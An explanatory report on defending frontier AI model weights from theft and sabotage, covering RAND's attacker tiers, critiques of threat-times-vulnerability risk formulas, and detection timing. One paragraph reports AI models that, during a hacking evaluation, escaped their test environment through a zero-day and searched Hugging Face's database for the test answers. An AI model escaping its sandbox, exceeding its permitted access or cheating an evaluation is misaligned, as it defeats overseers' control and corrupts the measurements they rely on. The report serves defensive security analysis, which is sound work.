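# Protecting frontier AI model weights and training infrastructure when the frequency of attack is unknown

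## What is protected, who might attack, and what is known of past attacks

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and the companies that train them have to decide how much to spend on protecting them from theft and sabotage. Protection costs money whether or not an attack ever comes. A theft may already have happened unnoticed, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

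Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI models from states, argued in the talk *Security* that the strict compartments in which the US government keeps its secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert and work beside a data centre. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that some of the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take around five years to develop and deploy. A developer that waits for a confirmed theft before starting on these measures could therefore lack them for years afterwards.

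### The assets and where they sit

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and, as Thiergart pointed out, remove the safety training that the developer put in before release. Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights because making them takes so much data, research, and above all computing power. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but still pays to run the model, which Nevo and colleagues estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word).

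During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state, so that the run can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as good to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints are also the developer's main way to recover from damage.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make a developer's training work better than its rivals'. They are much harder to keep from leaking than model weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which Nevo and colleagues consider an advantage for the defender because an unauthorised copy of that size is easier to spot or block. According to Thiergart, a valuable algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. Many more people also need to know these secrets than need access to the weights, and an engineer can memorise them and leave.

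The training infrastructure is everything the run depends on: the data centre, its specialised chips, the network, the power and cooling, and the software that lets the machines work together. Outsiders can usually find a large data centre, so secrecy does little to protect it.

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect model weights: training, research on the trained model, deployment inside the company, deployment to the public through an API (an interface through which customers' software sends requests), and deployment on the premises of another organisation. The weights have to be loaded on working machines while the model is training or answering questions, and are kept in storage the rest of the time. According to NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, API customers send inputs and get outputs back but cannot reach the weights.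 The machines that answer their requests still hold the weights, however, and are exposed to the internet. On-premises deployment puts a copy of the weights in the other organisation's custody.

Thiergart noted in May 2025 that, in practice, weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres. Keeping weights off local devices altogether is one of the measures RAND calls for at the second lowest of its five levels of protection.

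### Theft and sabotage

Information security usually sorts harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, because someone else gets a working model while the developer keeps its own. Sabotage is a loss of integrity if the attacker corrupts the training data or alters the weights, and a loss of availability if the attacker wipes the checkpoints or cuts the power.

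Theft and sabotage call for different defences, and sometimes for opposite ones. To prevent theft, Nevo and colleagues want all copies of the weights gathered on a small number of closely watched systems. To withstand sabotage, a developer wants spare copies, preferably far apart, but each spare is another copy that could be stolen. IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems, allows for this kind of conflict. As *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) describes, it splits security into seven requirements, all of which map onto confidentiality, integrity or availability, and lets the operator set a different level for each. RAND's levels have no such split. Nevo and colleagues studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left integrity and availability out of scope. A data centre could therefore meet a high RAND level and still have a power supply that a determined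 saboteur could cut.

Sabotage has received less attention than theft, and probably too little. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage grows as rivals catch up, because a state that already has a comparable model gains little by stealing another but could gain a lot by delaying its competitor when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. She warned that even sabotage that is very hard to detect and gradual at first could make a developer waste resources on an underperforming model and fall substantially behind. Hardware is one possible route for sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, from special forces operators to data centre executives, describes the US supply chain for AI infrastructure as highly exposed to espionage and to denial operations, which take equipment out of service. Some key data centre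 components come from Chinese manufacturers. Theft can also aid sabotage, since a rival that has stolen algorithmic secrets knows better where to do damage.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

Most discussions of who might attack use RAND's terms. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. They drew on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies.

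| Class | The operation RAND has in mind | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure, no existing access | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure, no existing access; also insiders, who have fewer resources but start inside | SL3 |
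| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | The routine work of leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies; the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 such operations a year | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

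The classes describe operations, not organisations, so an untargeted attack across the internet counts as OC2 even if the hacker group running it is capable of more. The budget ceiling at OC5 is a thousand times the one at OC3. A single scale is easy to use but rather crude. RAND's OC3 groups a criminal syndicate, a terrorist organisation and a disgruntled employee. Nevo and colleagues defend the grouping by arguing that robust defence against any of them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The threat model leaves out insiders below OC3, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) restates the five classes and also covers a finer vocabulary, with twelve types of actor and, separately, seven grades of sophistication.

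The levels guarantee less protection than their numbering suggests. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the operations in its class. The SL5 definition, as reproduced in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), is weaker and requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against attackers of that class. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, also criticises the word "likely", because RAND gives figures for the attacker's time and money but no probability for the defence. A developer that claims SL2 could therefore mean that it would stop 60% of attacks or 95%.

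The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the strongest attackers and the ones a frontier developer most needs to understand.

Attackers at the bottom of the scale can also do more than they could in 2024. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also for RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems as of April 2026 made offensive hacking far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND experiment, participants with AI help had shown no statistically significant improvement. The class definitions can still be used, since they measure an operation by the comparable human effort, but the examples attached to them are now less reliable. A hobbyist with a good AI agent may no longer be an OC1 attacker,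 and a developer that plans its defences around examples with hobbyists at the bottom and syndicates in the middle will probably underrate the hobbyists.

The only estimate of the companies' current security levels with any detail is informal. Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers in May 2025 were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. She stressed that none of this was public and that the judgement was her own.

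### What "risk-informed" means

Risk analysts ask what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. For example, an engineer with legitimate access might copy a late checkpoint and sell it. To answer the first question, analysts describe the theft in enough detail to identify which safeguards the engineer would have to get past. To answer the third, they assess what the developer or the public would lose once the buyer has the model.

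The second question combines two others: how often somebody tries (the attack frequency) and how likely an attempt is to succeed. RAND's experts scored the likelihood of success by rating, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for each class of attacker. The scores refer to a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues warn that the chance of at least one success rises if many attackers try. They do not estimate how many do. They report that opinions varied even more widely on how often attackers use the various methods, and which attackers do so, than on feasibility.

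A risk-informed decision uses estimates of risk alongside layered defence, engineering judgement and fixed rules. The term comes from nuclear regulation, which distinguishes it from a "risk-based" decision, one that follows from the calculated number alone. The difference matters a great deal when one of the numbers in the calculation is close to a guess. At SL3, for example, RAND asks for two independent layers of security. A developer can adopt that rule without estimating whether attacks will come once a year or once a century, because the rule guards against one layer failing unexpectedly. Estimates can then help with narrower choices, such as which of two weak points to fix first. Nevo and colleagues likewise present their own benchmarks as a way to inform a security team's decisions, not to replace them.

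### The public record

Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. They describe these as leaks, which are different from an outside attacker breaking into a developer's systems and stealing the weights.

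Thiergart described an engineer at Google, a company with a strong reputation for security, who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The case is an example of the theft of technical secrets, and it fits RAND's finding that experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

In the largest disclosures of 2026, the intruders were AI systems under test. In July, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI admitted that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to escape, then searched Hugging Face's production database for the answers to the test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user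 credentials. The account does not involve stolen frontier weights. But RAND advises defenders to assume zero-days starting at SL3, and in this case AI models exploited one without a criminal or government having sent them.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, differs from stealing weights because it requires no access to them. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several Chinese companies of distillation, and that China denies its developers have used the technique unfairly.

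On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their security measures against such attempts. Reuters saw the letters. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the agency's story, Alper reported that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington had immediately responded to requests for comment. She wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, a count that may include the leaks. Khanna's request is unusual because it covers attempts as well as successes. Full answers would give outsiders something close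 to a first count of attacks, limited to those the companies had noticed.

That limit is why an empty record cannot show that no theft has occurred. A theft becomes public only if the developer notices the intrusion, works out what was taken, and tells someone who publishes it. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced intruders often working for states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, and people who work in security have some interest in making the threat seem large. Still, both the company and the thief have reasons to keep a theft secret. A company that announces the loss of its weights alarms its customers and investors, and a state that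 has stolen a model benefits most from running it quietly.

None of this is evidence that a theft has taken place. Moving terabytes out of a monitored network unnoticed is hard, and RAND thinks even the most advanced states mount their top-priority operations infrequently. Outsiders cannot judge how many operations stay hidden. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that US spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which gives some idea of how much one state can do in a year before the public hears of it. Years without a known theft should reassure a developer only as far as a theft would have been likely to become known, and nobody has measured that likelihood.

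## Why the standard risk formula fails against attackers who choose

A security team that asks for money has to turn these uncertainties into a case that managers can weigh against other spending. The usual tool is a formula from engineering safety. It works well for floods and reactor accidents, where the hazard does not adapt to the defence.

### The formula in safety and in security

Safety engineers calculate risk as

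Risk = frequency of an initiating event × probability of harm given the event × consequence

An initiating event is the first event in a possible accident, such as a burst pipe in a reactor or high water in a river. Suppose a river reaches a dangerous height once in 50 years, the levee fails in one of ten such floods, and a failure costs $500 million. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million a year, which the city can compare with the price of a better levee.

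For floods, analysts can estimate each of these factors from evidence: frequency from river gauges, levee strength from engineering models, and loss from property records. Gauge records may cover only 50 to 100 years, so analysts extend them with geological traces of older floods. Even mature assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, but analysts can estimate how wrong they might be and check their predictions against later floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reports that forecasters used this kind of calculation for floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. Nuclear engineers developed the same idea into probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which follows the chains of failures that could lead from a first fault to a release of radiation.

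After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied a version of the formula to terrorism:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, or the number expected per year. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If an AI developer estimates 0.1 serious attempts a year to steal its weights, a 30% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of $2 billion, the risk comes to $60 million a year. A measure that halves the chance of success would then seem to be worth up to $30 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, but a real developer would also have to make up the number of attempts per year.

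Because the formula multiplies its terms, a low threat estimate can make a serious risk look small. Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett describe DHS staff who objected in 2010 that the formula gives zero risk whenever the reported threat is zero, however weak the target and however large the loss. A developer that has never noticed an attempt on its weights has much the same problem.

### Attack frequency depends on the defence

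A river does not inspect the levee before it rises. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, lists what anyone who estimates the probability of an attack has to predict. Wyss works at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. Some person or group, perhaps one that nobody has heard of yet, has to exist during the period in question. That group then has to

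- decide that an attack could achieve something it wants,
- find a usable way in and confirm that it works,
- obtain the tools, skills and information,
- accept the chance of failure and what failure would cost,
- accept the cost of the attempt itself, and
- conclude that no other known opportunity, at this site or anywhere else, serves its purpose better.

For model weights, the attacker's way in and chance of failure depend on the developer's security, which the formula already counts as vulnerability. What the attacker wants depends on what the weights are worth, which is closely related to consequence. How the target compares with the attacker's alternatives depends on the security of every other frontier developer, and on whether the attacker could get most of what it needs by distillation. The threat term therefore depends on the other two terms and on facts about other companies. Osborn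 and Groth reach the same conclusion about nuclear sites in *Special issue on Nuclear Physical Security Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*. They add that adversaries have shown they are willing to switch targets, so analysts cannot treat targets as mathematically independent either.

Multiplying the terms can still be valid for a single, fixed situation. The National Research Council accepted that analysts could in principle estimate each term conditional on the others and multiply the results. But it concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a simple product can't show how a choice that changes one term also changes the others. A developer needs to know about those effects when deciding what to buy.

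In the example above, the developer halves its vulnerability from 30% to 15%, and the formula halves the risk to $30 million a year. But suppose the only likely thieves want at least a 20% chance of success. They might give up, in which case the threat falls to zero and the measure was worth the full $60 million. They might instead go after a competitor with weaker security, which helps the developer but not the public, which would suffer equally from either theft. Or they might take the new spending as a sign that the weights are more valuable than they had thought and try twice as often, which brings the risk back to $60 million. The formula gives the same result in all three cases if the threat figure is set before the purchase. Wyss points out that the model can represent deterrence, or attackers moving to other targets, only if the analyst asks the experts for a new figure.

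The formula's terms can mislead even when the defence stays the same. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula for ignoring correlations among its components. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give the example of an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose a developer's vulnerability is 70% in one week out of ten, when engineers are bringing new machines into service, and 10% in the rest. Its average vulnerability is 16%, but an attacker who waits for a bad week succeeds 70% of the time, more than four times as often as the average suggests.

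Cox also objected that risks calculated separately with the formula do not add up properly, that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget, and that the three numbers are subjective and poorly defined. He preferred models in which the defender first works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. The analysis then produces an attack probability, so an expert does not have to supply one at the start.

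Doubts about applying probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) to deliberate attacks are nearly as old as the method. Norman Rasmussen led the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which established PRA for nuclear power. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (1976), he considered whether it could also be applied to safeguards, the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. He thought the techniques could help in developing safeguards but that an overall quantitative assessment was "at present beyond the capability of the methodology". Wyss attributes the difficulty to attacks not being random.

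### Attackers who know what the defender does not

An estimate of attack probability can also become wrong once the attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably will not work, and carries out the third. The attacks the defender ranked highest now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead copy the defender's judgement about which attack is most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens because the defender ranked it first, and a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

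Secrecy would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox's main example does not depend on a leak. An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using ordinary analysis would predict attack B with certainty and protect heavily against it.

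Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B, and otherwise the attacker uses A. The right defence changes, although the defender has learned nothing and neither target is weaker. The table follows from Brown and Cox's figures. In its last row, the attacker can check both attacks, prefers A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.

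| What the attacker can check beforehand | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths, B heavily protected | Expected deaths, both lightly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know how much the attacker can check cannot find out which row applies, even by carefully questioning their own experts. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that means protecting both targets lightly, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. Without any protection, a better-informed attacker is less likely to attack but more likely to cause losses. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% when the attacker knows nothing to 72% when the attacker can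 check both plans. Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can reduce the threat, but they base this on the 28% chance of no attack in the last row, not on losses.

Attackers of AI developers are well placed to do this kind of research. Much of the software and hardware in a data centre is openly available or on general sale. A well-funded group can build a copy and test its method there until it works, without producing any activity the developer could detect.

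A long record of past attacks may not solve the problem. Brown and Cox constructed a hypothetical record of more than 2,000 attacks in which the defender sees only the totals, while the attackers know which of their teams were elite.

| Who attacked | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
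| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of team succeed about twice as often with B as with A. The totals make the defender look four times as vulnerable to A as to B only because the elite teams have mostly used A. If the defender relies on the totals and strengthens its defences against A, and the attackers move to B, their success rate roughly doubles. A developer could make the same mistake if its logs show that network intrusions get further than attempts to recruit its staff. The staff may be the weaker point, and the best attackers may have preferred the network so far.

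These constructed examples show that accurate figures for past attacks, the evidence developers most obviously lack, would not be enough to decide where to spend. The examples do not show how often real estimates go wrong.

### What a record without thefts can support

AI developers have no such record in any case. Suppose five frontier developers have each gone four years without a known theft of weights by an intruder, leaving aside the leaks of the Meta and Mistral models. A standard calculation gives an upper limit on the rate of theft consistent with those 20 developer-years.

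If thefts happen at random at a constant rate of r per developer per year, the probability of seeing none in 20 developer-years is e^(−20r). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−20r) = 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/20, or about 0.15 thefts per developer per year. The record is also consistent with a rate of zero. If one of the leaks counted as a theft, the upper bound would rise to about 0.24.

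This bound assumes that every theft becomes known. If only one theft in four is detected by the developer and made public, the rate of known thefts is r/4, the 20 developer-years count as only five, and the bound becomes 3/5, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, a developer would have about a 45% chance of losing its weights at least once in a given year. If one theft in ten becomes known, the bound is 1.5 a year. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the product of the number of developer-years and the fraction of thefts that become known, and nobody knows that fraction.

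Waiting for more data would take too long. To bring the bound down to 0.01 a year, five developers would need 60 years without a theft even if every theft became public, and 240 years if one in four did.

The assumptions behind the calculation are also doubtful:

- **The rate is not constant.** The weights of a frontier model are worth more now than four years ago, and AI systems have made hacking easier, as Sperisen and colleagues found. Quiet early years therefore count for less than the calculation assumes.
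- **The developer-years are not independent.** Developers use many of the same chips, suppliers and software packages, so one undisclosed flaw could expose several of them in the same month. Twenty developer-years hold less information than twenty separate trials.
- **Detection depends on the thief.** A clumsy criminal is much more likely to appear in the record than a top-priority state operation. For OC5 attackers the fraction of thefts that become known may be close to zero, and the upper bound then has no practical limit.

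Even a perfect count of thefts would not give the threat term, because that term measures attempts. A rate of 0.15 thefts a year could come from 0.15 attempts a year that always succeed or from 15 attempts a year that succeed once in a hundred. To get from thefts to attempts, the analyst has to divide by the vulnerability, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is uncertain and has changed over the period. An attacker who has found a way in and is waiting for a better model does not appear in the count of thefts or of attempts.

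Nuclear security has a longer history but not much more data. *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), a chapter in the National Academies' study of US nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, found that only 26 of 140,000 entries in the Global Terrorism Database mention commercial nuclear facilities. It describes how the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated the frequency of attack despite the lack of data. The institute reasoned that large attacks take so much preparation that the United States should expect fewer than one a year. Many of the possible targets are not nuclear plants, and an attack on a nuclear plant would hit only one of the 103 reactors then operating. The institute therefore put the frequency below about 0.01 per reactor per year.

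AI developers cannot use that argument, because only a handful of frontier developers share the attacks and the states in RAND's OC4 class routinely conduct espionage.

### The case for estimating attack likelihood anyway

Some experienced risk analysts think the critics reject probabilistic risk analysis too soon. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended its use against terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for earthquakes as much as for attackers, and that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. As the National Academies summarise it, they deal with adaptation by treating the analysis as a snapshot. Analysts estimate probabilities for today's attackers and defences, and estimate them again when the defences change.

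This is a reasonable reply to the example of the developer that halves its vulnerability. The developer would ask its experts for two threat figures, one for before the purchase and one for after, so it would no longer assume that attackers ignore what it does. But the calculated benefit would then depend on the difference between two guesses, one of them about a situation that does not exist yet.

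Brown and Cox replied the following year, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that intelligence analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have. They also disputed the quality of expert forecasts, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expert judgements about political events did slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a US military crisis-prediction project that required 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project in which naive models came close to that target, largely by predicting that the future would resemble the recent past. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a model that predicted each year that no weights would be stolen would have an excellent score until the first theft.

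The National Academies were at first sceptical of Ezell's position but later supported it. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by their National Research Council, identified mathematical and statistical mistakes in the DHS assessment and raised doubts about how DHS modelled terrorists. The review committee thought fixed probabilities unsuitable for adversaries who watch the defence and plan around it. A 2016 National Academies committee endorsed risk assessment for nuclear security, and called this a substantial departure from such conclusions.

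The National Academies particularly recommended event trees and expert elicitation. An event tree starts from an attack and branches at each uncertain point, such as whether an alarm works, with a probability on each branch. Analysts can revise the branches to account for how guards and attackers respond to each other. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements where data are missing. The organisers choose experts from all the relevant fields, train them to recognise common biases, have them discuss the evidence, and record both their agreements and disagreements. The committee expected the scenarios to be incomplete and the uncertainties large, but it saw no fundamental technical limit to the analysis and thought it more rigorous and transparent than planning around a single prescribed attacker. It was most confident about comparisons between options at the same site,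 made by the same experts on comparable assumptions.

The practical results the committee cites are better evidence for event trees than for attack probabilities. After the Electric Power Research Institute's study, DHS backed an assessment of every US nuclear plant. Analysts postulated a range of attacks and worked through each on paper. They found that the important scenarios differed from site to site, that meeting the official standard did not guarantee negligible risk, and that modest changes in design or procedure could make a plant more resistant. The analysts reached these useful findings by asking what would happen if an attack came, rather than how often one would come.

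Work on estimating attack frequency continues at the American Nuclear Society. *A Risk-Informed Framework for Managing Nuclear Facility Security Risks* (2025), a working group's presentation for the Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management, argues that safety analysts once faced the same objections. A 1957 US government report recorded the view that the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident was unknowable. Experts have since estimated the frequency of large loss-of-coolant accidents caused by a major pipe break, although no reactor has ever had one. Their estimates span orders of magnitude but are still useful. The Reactor Safety Study concluded that small leaks of coolant could matter more than large ones, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported this conclusion. The group believes that 50 years of PRA have provided the tools to estimate attack likelihood too, but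 acknowledges that methods for estimating attack frequencies do not exist yet. It is writing guidance on the subject.

The comparison with pipe breaks is a good answer to the objection that attacks are too rare to count, but a much weaker one to the problem that attackers make choices. Experts on pipes can study corrosion and metal fatigue, and strengthening one pipe does not make another more likely to burst. The working group also quotes Rasmussen's hope that these methods might one day yield meaningful quantitative assessments, but he was referring to how effective safeguards would be, not how often anyone would try to get past them.

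### Warning for days and investment for years

Wyss criticizes attack probabilities but still sees a use for them. He separates short-term protection, which relies on intelligence about particular threats, from investment meant to last for years. In the short term, even a rough probability, or just the word "likely", is meaningful and useful. If an intelligence agency warns a developer that a known group is approaching its engineers, most of the questions on Wyss's list already have answers. The group exists, it wants the weights, and it has chosen its target. The developer can restrict access for a few weeks, then relax the restrictions when the danger has passed. If the warning is mistaken, the developer loses some work.

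A data centre will stand for many years, and some of the strongest protective measures take years to put in place. The probability of attack could change suddenly in that time, even long after the data centre is built. Wyss notes that new adversaries may form, old ones may change their aims or their tolerance for failure, and attack tools may become cheaper. Improvements at another site may also make this one the more attractive target. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, allowed for such changes when it funded long-term protection. According to the National Research Council, it cut the weight of threat in some grant programmes from 0.20 to 0.10 so that priorities would depend less on current assumptions about attackers.

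A developer that insists on a long-term attack probability can present it as a single number or as a range, and Wyss thinks both fail. Managers will mistake a single number for a measurement when it is a guess, and the full range may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose experts can say only that serious attempts on the weights will happen somewhere between once in a thousand years and once a year. A security measure that halves a 30% chance of losing $2 billion in each attempt is then worth anywhere from $300,000 to $300 million a year. Almost any price a vendor might quote falls inside that range.

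## Conditional risk: the expected loss if an attack is made

Nuclear security analysts lack a trustworthy attack frequency too, and they usually leave it out. They assume that somebody attacks and calculate the loss to expect from that attack. The result is the conditional risk:

Conditional risk = (1 − P_E) × C

Conditional risk is the expected loss if an attack is made, (1 − P_E) × C. P_E, the probability of system effectiveness, is the chance that the protection defeats a specified attacker, so 1 − P_E is the chance that the attack succeeds. C is the consequence, the loss if it succeeds. *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) gives the full risk formula, which also multiplies by the likelihood of attack. Conditional risk sets that likelihood to one.

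Ek (2015), in *Risk-Based Approach for Security Management*, explains why analysts leave out the likelihood of an attack. Nobody can predict an attacker's motives, but the chance that an attack succeeds is far easier to estimate and control. Much of that chance depends on things the operator owns and can test, such as sensors, doors, and the time guards take to arrive.

Conditional risk sets the likelihood of an attack to one without predicting that an attack will happen. Similarly, a carmaker that crashes a car into a wall at 40 miles an hour learns how passengers would fare, but not how often customers hit walls. The standard formula gives risk in dollars per year, while conditional risk is in dollars per attempt. If each attempt has a 30% chance of causing a $2 billion loss, the conditional risk is $600 million, whether thieves try every month or never. A manager who mistook that figure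 for an annual loss could approve far too large a security budget.

### Interruption, neutralisation and the critical detection point

Analysts do not guess P_E in one go. Snell, Rivers and Shull, in *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies (NUSAM)*, report on a project of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that split it into two factors:

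P_E = P_I × P_N

P_I, the probability of interruption, is the chance that the responders arrive in time to stop the attacker. P_N, the probability of neutralisation, is the chance that they then defeat the attacker. At a nuclear plant the responders are armed guards. If a thief were stealing data from an AI developer over the network, the responders would be the security team, and they would neutralise the thief by cutting off every route by which data is leaving.

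Detection, delay and response together determine whether the responders arrive in time. Ek points out that the delay from a barrier helps only after somebody has detected the attack. A steel door that takes an hour to cut through gives little protection if a thief can work on it all weekend unnoticed. Analysts therefore start from the moment the attack would be complete, subtract the time the responders need, and find the last place the attacker could set off an alarm before that time, which is called the critical detection point. An alarm after that point comes too late to stop the attack, however reliable the sensor.

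In a hypothetical theft of weights, an outsider has stolen an employee's credentials, and the security team needs two hours from the first alarm to trace and stop the intrusion.

| Where the thief could set off an alarm | Chance of detection | Time left until the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Login with the stolen credentials | 20% | 30 hours |
| Bulk reading of the weights | 50% | 8 hours |
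| Large transfer out of the network | 75% | 1 hour |

Only the first two alarms leave the team its two hours, so the critical detection point is the bulk reading. P_I is the chance that at least one of the timely alarms works:

P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The third alarm, on outgoing data, is the most likely of the three to detect the theft, but it adds nothing to P_I because the thief would finish an hour before the team could act. The developer could make it useful without improving any sensor, by limiting outgoing data to slow the transfer. If five hours then remained when the alarm sounded, the critical detection point would move to the third alarm, and P_I would rise to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.9.

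This calculation assumes the alarms are independent, but they may not be. A thief with a senior administrator's account might look normal both at login and while reading the weights. Snell and colleagues show that when two sensors tend to miss the same attackers, analysts can safely count on no more than the better sensor alone. That would lower the first P_I from 0.6 to 0.5. Yadav and colleagues say that assuming independence makes the method conservative, as does using cautious values for each sensor. Cautious values do, but assuming independence can just as easily make the defence look stronger than it is.

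Delay and response times are also uncertain, but a critical detection point exists only if each is a single number. A team that usually needs two hours but occasionally needs ten will sometimes be too late even if the alarm on bulk reading goes off. Some simulation programs account for this by drawing the times from a range.

P_N is harder to estimate, because it depends on what people do under pressure. The IAEA project documented two established kinds of table-top exercise, in which staff play out an attack by hand on maps of the site, and found that the two could produce very different values of P_N for the same scenario. The P_E values of two sites are therefore comparable only if both sites used the same method.

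The scheme is best suited to analyzing attacks by outsiders. Ek notes that a security system mostly works by keeping attackers away from their targets, but against insiders the defender has to detect malicious actions instead. An engineer whose job is to handle the weights already has access to them, so a developer that calculated P_E only for intruders would leave out a large part of its security problem.

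### The design basis threat

P_E is meaningful only for a specified attacker, because a sensor that reliably detects one kind of intruder may fail completely against another. Nuclear regulators therefore use a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets one for the commercial reactors it licenses. It includes the number of attackers and their likely characteristics, but the details are secret.

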